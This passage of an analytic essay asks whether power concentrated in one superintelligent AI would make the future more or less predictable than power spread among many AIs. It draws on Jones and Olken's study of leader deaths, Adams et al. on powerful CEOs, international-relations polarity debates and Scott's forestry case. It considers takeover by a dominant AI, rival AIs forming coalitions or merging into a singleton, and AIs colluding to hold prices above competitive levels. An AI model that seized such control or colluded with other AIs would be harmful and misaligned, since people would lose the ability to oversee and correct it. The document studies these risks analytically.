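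This assumes that every AI has the same amount of power. If one AI has half the power, 99 independent AIs share the rest equally, and each of the 100 has a 50% chance of being aligned, the standard deviation of the share of power held by aligned AIs is about 0.25, compared with 0.5 for a single AI with all the power and 0.05 for 100 equally powerful AIs.

### Are a few rivals the hardest to predict?

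The reasons for expecting a crowd to be predictable don't apply well to three or four AIs. Economists and biologists can treat a very large population as a whole if no member has much influence over it. With a handful of AIs, each one's choices change the prospects of all the others, and there are too few for their differences to cancel out. A forecaster then has to use game theory, which often allows many outcomes, and has to know about each AI individually.

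Suppose one of five AIs has 30 per cent of all military power and the others have 17.5 per cent each. The strongest can defeat any one rival, but any two rivals together have 35 per cent and could defeat it. The rivals can foresee a takeover, which gives them a reason to unite. A forecaster who looked only at the strongest AI's lead might miss this and expect it to take over. The four rivals can form six different pairs. If each pair is equally likely to form first, the forecaster has about 2.6 bits of uncertainty about which one will, before considering what the strongest AI might offer a rival to stay out.

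With many rivals, agreements to avoid competing are usually harder to keep. Suppose n identical sellers agree on a high price and share the profit equally. In any round, one of them can undercut the rest and take the whole profit, but the others will then start a price war that leaves nobody any profit in later rounds. If a seller values profit in the next round at δ times profit today, keeping the agreement is worth 1/(n(1 − δ)) times the total profit of one round. Cheating is worth 1. The agreement can therefore last only if

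δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Two sellers need δ to be at least 0.5, while 100 sellers need 0.99.

Humans might find a δ of 0.99 demanding, but that depends on how long a round lasts. If AIs can change their prices every day, and value profit only 1 per cent less for each year they have to wait, δ is about 0.99997. By this formula, roughly 36,000 of them could keep prices high. They would also have to agree on a price and notice quickly when one of them cheated. Gode and Sunder's random programs could do neither, because they had no memory. Clever and patient AIs might therefore make a market less competitive than random programs would. In the simulated markets of Fish and colleagues, language models already kept prices above the competitive level. Having thousands of AIs would not guarantee the kind of competition that Hanson's method needs.

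Some evidence also suggests that many rivals can be harder to predict than a few. In the learning games of Sanders and colleagues, adding players made it harder for play to settle down. In the model of Bielawski and colleagues, a huge population of drivers could produce chaotic traffic because they all reacted to the same crowding. A large population is easier to predict only if its members don't all react in the same way at once, and if the forecaster wants totals or long-run averages. It is probably still harder to predict who ends up in charge among a few AIs of similar strength than among thousands of weak ones, because a single broken alliance among the few could change the answer.

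### Rivals that merge

A few strong AIs might not remain rivals. Bostrom's chapter also considers whether a world with several powers could later form a singleton, and superintelligences would have a reason to form one by agreement. Suppose two AIs are deciding whether to fight over 100 units of resources they share. Both think that A would have a 60 per cent chance of winning and that the war would destroy a fifth of the resources. If they fight, A can expect 48 units on average and B can expect 32. Any peaceful division that gives A between 48 and 68 units is therefore at least as good for both as fighting. A forecaster who knew the odds and how much war would destroy could narrow A's share to this range without knowing either AI's goal.

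The two may also disagree about the odds. If A thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning and B thinks it has a 60 per cent chance, A expects 64 units from a war and B expects 48. These add up to 112, so no fixed division can satisfy them both. Sharing evidence might bring their estimates together. Otherwise, they may be able to agree on shares that depend on what happens later.

If they do merge, they could build one AI that gives a certain weight to each of their goals and acts to achieve as much as possible of the combination. With fixed weights, a forecaster could treat it as a single agent with a mixed goal. But Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, showed in *Toward Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that fixed weights are generally not the best deal for parties with different beliefs. He looked for policies that are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better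 for one party, by its own beliefs, without being worse for the other. Under such a policy, the weights change as evidence comes in:

new weight of A / new weight of B = (old weight of A / old weight of B) × (probability A gave to the evidence / probability B gave to it)

Suppose A and B start with equal weights. A thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a distant asteroid contains platinum, and B thinks the chance is 20 per cent. If the merged AI finds platinum there, it will give A's goal 80 per cent of the weight from then on. If it finds none, B's goal will get 80 per cent. The arrangement works like a bet. A expects an average weight of 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20 = 68 per cent, and so does B. Each therefore prefers this to a permanent 50 per cent, although their weights always add up to 100 per cent.

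A forecaster who knows the merged AI's goals on its first day may therefore be wrong about its later goals, even if its program never changes. She also needs to know what each party believed when they merged and what the AI will observe. Over a long time, the weights may shift almost entirely to one side. Suppose A gives each of 1,000 independent events a 60 per cent chance of happening, B gives each a 50 per cent chance, and A is right. By the end, A's goal will probably have more than a million times the weight of B's. To predict this when they merged, the forecaster would need to know that A was right about the events, which even B, a superintelligence, did not know.

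## Has concentrated power made human affairs more predictable?

No AI has ever ruled a country, so the nearest evidence comes from people who ran countries, companies and forests with few others able to overrule them. They were human and had far less power than a singleton would, but researchers have measured how much results vary when one person decides.

### One boss or a hundred

Sah and Stiglitz (1991), in *The Quality of Managers in Centralized Versus Decentralized Organizations*, worked out why results might vary more when power is concentrated. In their model, some managers are good at choosing other managers and some are bad. The boss of each organization alone picks his successor and everyone below him. An economy is more centralized if more of its managers work in large organizations. Sah and Stiglitz proved that centralization doesn't change the average number of good managers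 but makes the number vary more over time.

Suppose a good boss picks a good manager 90 per cent of the time and a bad boss does so 10 per cent of the time. In the long run, half of all bosses are good. An economy of 100 one-person firms will have about 50 good managers, with a standard deviation of 5. In a single company with 100 managers, about 90 will be good if a good boss appointed them, and about 10 if a bad boss did. The average is still 50, but the standard deviation is 40.

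Measured by entropy, however, the company is more predictable than the 100 firms. A forecaster who wants to know exactly which managers are good has 100 bits of uncertainty about the firms but only about 48 about the company, because everyone in the company owes their job to the same person. Entropy depends on how many outcomes are likely, not on how far apart they are. Concentrated power can therefore reduce the number of likely outcomes, as the case for one dominant AI requires, while making the forecaster's typical error much larger when she predicts a total.

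The extra variation disappears if she knows what the boss was like. Once she learns that a good boss appointed the company's managers, she can expect 90 of them to be good, give or take 3, which is more precise than her forecast for the 100 firms.

A dominant AI would resemble this boss, since it would choose its own successors and helpers. But bad bosses in the model sometimes choose good successors, so a company with a bad boss eventually gets a good one, after ten generations on average in this example. A bad AI that copied its goal exactly into its successors would never produce a good one.

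Structure also affects which projects go ahead. Sah and Stiglitz, in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, had already studied how individual errors add up under central and divided authority. In an example from their later paper, a project needs approval from only one of two managers in the decentralized economy, but from both in the centralized one. Suppose each of ten independent AIs has a 20 per cent chance of trying something dangerous, and none can stop the others. The chance that at least one will try it is 89 per cent, and with 100 AIs it is practically certain. A single AI with the same 20 per cent chance probably won't try it, which is safer, but a forecaster can be less sure of the outcome.

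### What happens when a ruler dies?

It is hard to test whether leaders affect economic growth, because countries often replace them when the economy is doing badly. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) studied leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. They collected data on 1,108 national leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, and had enough growth data for 57 of these deaths. For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before with the five years after, leaving out the year of the death, and tested whether the change was unusually large for that country.

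It often was. The variance of the changes was about 31 per cent greater than chance would produce. Growth in these countries typically varied by about 6 percentage points from year to year, so two five-year averages would usually differ by about 3.8 points even if leaders had no effect. A change of leader raised that difference to about 4.3 points. From this, Jones and Olken estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 points a year to growth.

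The effect came from autocracies. Among the 29 autocrats in the sample, a difference of one standard deviation in leader quality changed annual growth by about 2.1 percentage points, while the deaths of 22 democratic leaders had no detectable effect. The evidence was strongest for autocrats who ruled without political parties, although the sample included only nine of them.

The deaths did not change growth in any consistent direction. China's economy grew by 1.7 per cent a year under Mao Zedong and by 5.9 per cent afterwards, but across all 57 deaths the average change was almost exactly zero, and neither the leader's age nor his time in office helped to predict the change in a given case. A forecaster who hears that an autocrat has died should therefore widen her range of likely growth rates, but she has no reason to raise or lower its midpoint.

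Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, tested the result using all changes of leader, not only deaths. They measured how well the leaders' identities accounted for their countries' growth, then shuffled the order of the leaders within each country 1,000 times, keeping the length of each leader's rule the same. If leaders made no difference, the real order should do no better than a typical shuffle, but it accounted for growth better than all but three of them. The effect was again about 1.5 points. The evidence was strong in countries that had moved between autocracy and democracy, borderline in those that had always been autocracies, and weak in those that had always been democracies.

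Jones and Olken thought democratic institutions restrain leaders. Berry and Fowler suggested that democracies may instead choose leaders who are more alike. If restraint matters more, the world becomes harder to predict as soon as an AI escapes it. If similarity matters more, even an unrestrained AI might be fairly predictable, provided all the AIs likely to win have much the same goals.

Even when we know that rulers matter, it is hard to tell which ones are good. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) tried to estimate each national leader's contribution to economic growth since 1950. It could confidently distinguish a leader's effect from zero for only about 45 of the 650 leaders who had ruled for at least three years and had complete growth data. Assuming that all leaders were equally good gave smaller errors than judging each by the average growth rate during their time in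 office. On average, the paper's best method credited a leader with only about a sixth of the difference between growth during their time in office and typical growth. Easterly and Pennings agreed that autocrats vary more in quality than democratic leaders, but growth in autocracies is also noisier, so the autocrats who made a difference are no easier to identify.

An autocrat is probably the closest human counterpart to a dominant AI, but he depends on soldiers and officials who may disobey him. Jones and Olken found no effect in the poorest countries, and speculated that some of these states were too weak for any leader to have much influence. An AI that did its own work would not have this problem. If the pattern continues beyond human rulers, which nobody can check, the AI's character would matter more than any autocrat's has, and an outsider who didn't know it would be correspondingly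 worse at predicting the result.

### Powerful chief executives

Companies provide many more cases than countries. Adams, Almeida and Ferreira, in *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance*, studied 336 large American firms between 1992 and 1999. They treated a chief executive as more powerful if he had founded the company, was the only top manager on its board, or held several top titles, such as chairman and president. They expected companies with powerful chief executives to do very well or very badly more often, because these executives don't have to compromise with colleagues who disagree.

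One study compared the fifth of firms with the most powerful chief executives to the fifth with the least powerful. The first group included both the best and the worst performers. After adjusting for stock market movements, average monthly returns varied almost twice as much between firms in that group, with a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points against 0.7 in the other.

Founders may run riskier businesses, so Adams and colleagues also controlled for each firm's age, size, debt and industry. The returns of firms run by their founders still varied about 22 per cent more over time. The evidence for the other two signs of power was weaker, and whether the chief executive helped to choose the directors made no difference.

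The effect also depended on how much choice the industry left to managers. All three signs of power went with more variable returns in industries such as machinery, where experts thought managers had a lot of freedom, but power made virtually no difference in industries such as oil refining, where they had less. Someone with complete authority inside a company can still have few options, because customers, costs and regulators determine most of what the company does. This fits Hanson's view that competition can make an agent's preferences irrelevant. An AI without rivals would be at the other extreme, with very few outside limits on its choices.

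Berry and Fowler, however, found little evidence that chief executives affect their firms' performance. They compared successive chief executives at the same firm, while Adams and colleagues compared powerful chief executives with weaker ones. Both could be right if most chief executives have too little freedom to matter and a few have a lot. But the disagreement makes the corporate evidence weaker than the evidence about autocrats.

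### Two great powers, several or one

Specialists in international relations have debated for decades whether the world is more stable with few great powers or many. Kenneth Waltz, in *The Stability of a Bipolar World* (1964), argued that two is the safest number. Each power knows which rival to watch and relies mainly on its own forces, whose strength it can judge better than the loyalty of allies. With several powers, each has to guess who will side with whom, and a wrong guess can start a war. Waltz later conceded that two rivals are prone to overreact to each other, but he thought overreaction was less dangerous than miscalculation.

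Counting the possible alignments supports part of his case. Two great powers can oppose each other in only one way, but five can divide into two camps in 15 ways. A forecaster who thinks all 15 are equally likely has about 3.9 bits of uncertainty over who will be on which side.

Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer reached the opposite conclusion in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, also published in 1964. With more powers, a country's opponent in one dispute is more likely to be its partner in another, which gives both a reason to hold back. Each country also has less attention for any one rival. Suppose a quarrel can turn into a war only if a country devotes at least 10 per cent of its attention to the other side. Two powers can give each other all their attention, but if there are twelve and each divides its attention equally among the other eleven, each rival gets only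 about 9 per cent.

Waltz, Deutsch and Singer were all asking about war, and a peaceful world is not necessarily predictable. Deutsch and Singer's world of many powers might avoid a great war because of shifting partnerships that no forecaster could follow in detail. A forecaster could then correctly predict that there will be no great war but still be wrong about almost every alliance.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States had no equal. William Wohlforth argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) that its lead was so large and obvious that nobody would fight it for first place, and that other states would find it very hard to combine against it. An observer could be confident that the United States ranked first without knowing what it would do next. Nuno Monteiro pointed out in *Unrest Assured* (2011) that the country had been at war for more than half of the years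 since the Cold War ended. Those wars depended heavily on decisions in Washington, which nobody could have predicted from the balance of power alone.

Statistical tests have not settled the dispute. *Capability Distribution, Uncertainty, and Major Power War* (1972), by Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey, found that among major powers from 1820 to 1965, greater concentration of power went with less war in the twentieth century but more war in the nineteenth. Edward Mansfield found in 1992 that wars between major powers were most common at intermediate levels of concentration, so both camps could be partly right.

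The question is hard to settle partly because modern history has had only one long period with two dominant powers and one short period with a single leading power. Nuclear weapons also arrived at almost the same time as the two-power world, so nobody can confidently separate the effects of the two. The United States was never close to being a singleton. It could defeat most countries in open battle, but it couldn't stop others from building nuclear weapons or make the governments it installed last. Wohlforth's argument about first place would apply more strongly to an AI that no coalition could defeat. Such an AI would remove forecasters' uncertainty about wars between great powers, but not about what the AI itself wants.

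### A forest made easy to count

Rulers can also simplify what they govern. The political scientist James C. Scott began his book *Seeing Like a State* (1998) with the "scientific forestry" that officials in Prussia and Saxony developed in the late eighteenth century. Their governments wanted a steady income from timber and firewood, but an old forest contained trees of many kinds and ages, and nobody knew how much wood there was. To find out, foresters sent assistants to hammer a nail into every tree, using a different colour for each of five sizes. The number of nails missing from each colour's supply gave the number of trees of that size.

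The foresters then changed the forest to suit their calculations. They cleared the undergrowth and planted trees of the same age in straight rows, often only Norway spruce. A manager could look up in a table how much wood a plot would yield at a given age. He no longer needed to tell individual trees apart, and unskilled workers could follow simple rules. The method was a great success for the first generation of trees, which took about 80 years to mature, and other countries copied it.

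The second generation often grew badly. Scott quotes an estimate that yields fell by 20 to 30 per cent over two or three generations of pure spruce. The first planting had lived on rich soil left by the old forest. The new forest did not replenish that soil, because the foresters had removed many of the plants, animals and fungi that kept it fertile. Rows of identical trees were also more vulnerable to storms and pests. Foresters later put up boxes for nesting birds and brought in ant colonies to replace some of what the old forest had provided. Ashby would have recognized the problem, since the planners had removed variety that absorbed disturbances and then had to supply it themselves.

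Suppose a forest has equal numbers of ten species, and every decade each species has an independent 5 per cent chance of being wiped out by its own pest. The forest has a 40 per cent chance of losing at least one species in a decade, but practically no chance of losing all ten. A forest of spruce alone has a 95 per cent chance of losing nothing and a 5 per cent chance of losing everything. The spruce forest is easier to predict, in the sense that a forecaster has about 0.3 bits of uncertainty about how much of it will die, compared with about 1.3 for the mixed forest. Her forecast of no losses will probably be right for several decades, but when it is wrong, the whole spruce forest will die.

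This is the human case closest to Bostrom's idea of an agent that arranges matter to maximize one valued thing. The foresters had a definite goal and nearly complete power over the trees. People who had used the forest for grazing, food and medicine lost out because the foresters planned only for wood. But the foresters could not control the weather or pests, and they understood little of what made the soil fertile. Scott also chose the case to illustrate an argument about states, so it can't show how often such plans fail.

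### Would a superintelligence be different?

A superintelligence would not die of old age, so it could spare the world the uncertainty of a succession. But death also limits how far any one ruler can take a country. Suppose ten unrelated autocrats rule in succession over 200 years. Good and bad ones partly cancel out, and the standard deviation of their average effect on growth falls from Jones and Olken's 2.1 points a year to about 0.7. With one autocrat for the whole 200 years, it stays at 2.1. A single ruler one standard deviation better than average would leave the country roughly 60 times as rich as an average one would, compared with less than four times for an equally lucky run of ten. A bad ruler would do harm on the same scale. A forecaster who knows nothing about the rulers in advance would therefore be much less certain of the country's wealth after 200 years under one ruler than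 under ten.

The forecaster would have time to learn, though. Easterly and Pennings had trouble isolating leaders' effects partly because most leaders don't stay long enough for the evidence to build up, and partly because the effect of a very long reign is hard to separate from the country's other characteristics. The forecaster doesn't need to separate them to predict what comes next. If growth were as noisy as in Jones and Olken's data, 36 years of records would be enough to estimate average growth to within about one percentage point. She could then expect similar growth to continue if the ruler never changed, although by that time it might be too late to choose a different ruler.

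Mistakes cause all the variation in Sah and Stiglitz's model, and greater knowledge would help an AI avoid them. The managers in the model all want the same thing and differ only in skill. If every candidate for power were extremely skilled and wanted what people want, it would hardly matter which one won. But superintelligences could differ in their goals, and skill makes those differences matter more, because a skilled ruler is more likely than a foolish one to carry out its worst plans.

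Human rulers also change their minds and want many things at once. An AI with one fixed goal would be more consistent, so knowing its goal would help forecasters more than knowing an autocrat's. Much of the extra variation under powerful managers, autocrats and chief executives comes from outsiders not knowing what the person in charge is like. If outsiders could find out what a dominant AI wanted and how capable it was, most of that variation would disappear, as it did for the forecaster who learned about the boss. Finding this out may not be easy, since economists still can't tell which leaders were good for growth in most countries, even after seeing the results.

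The forest failed for another reason, which was that the foresters themselves were wrong about the second generation of trees. Everyone knew that they wanted wood, and nobody had the power to stop them, but a forecaster who trusted their tables would have been right only about the first generation. A superintelligence might understand soil far better than they did, but it would also attempt far larger changes, some of them without precedent. It could test each plan on a small area first and leave the rest alone until the results were in, but in the German forests that would have meant waiting about a century.
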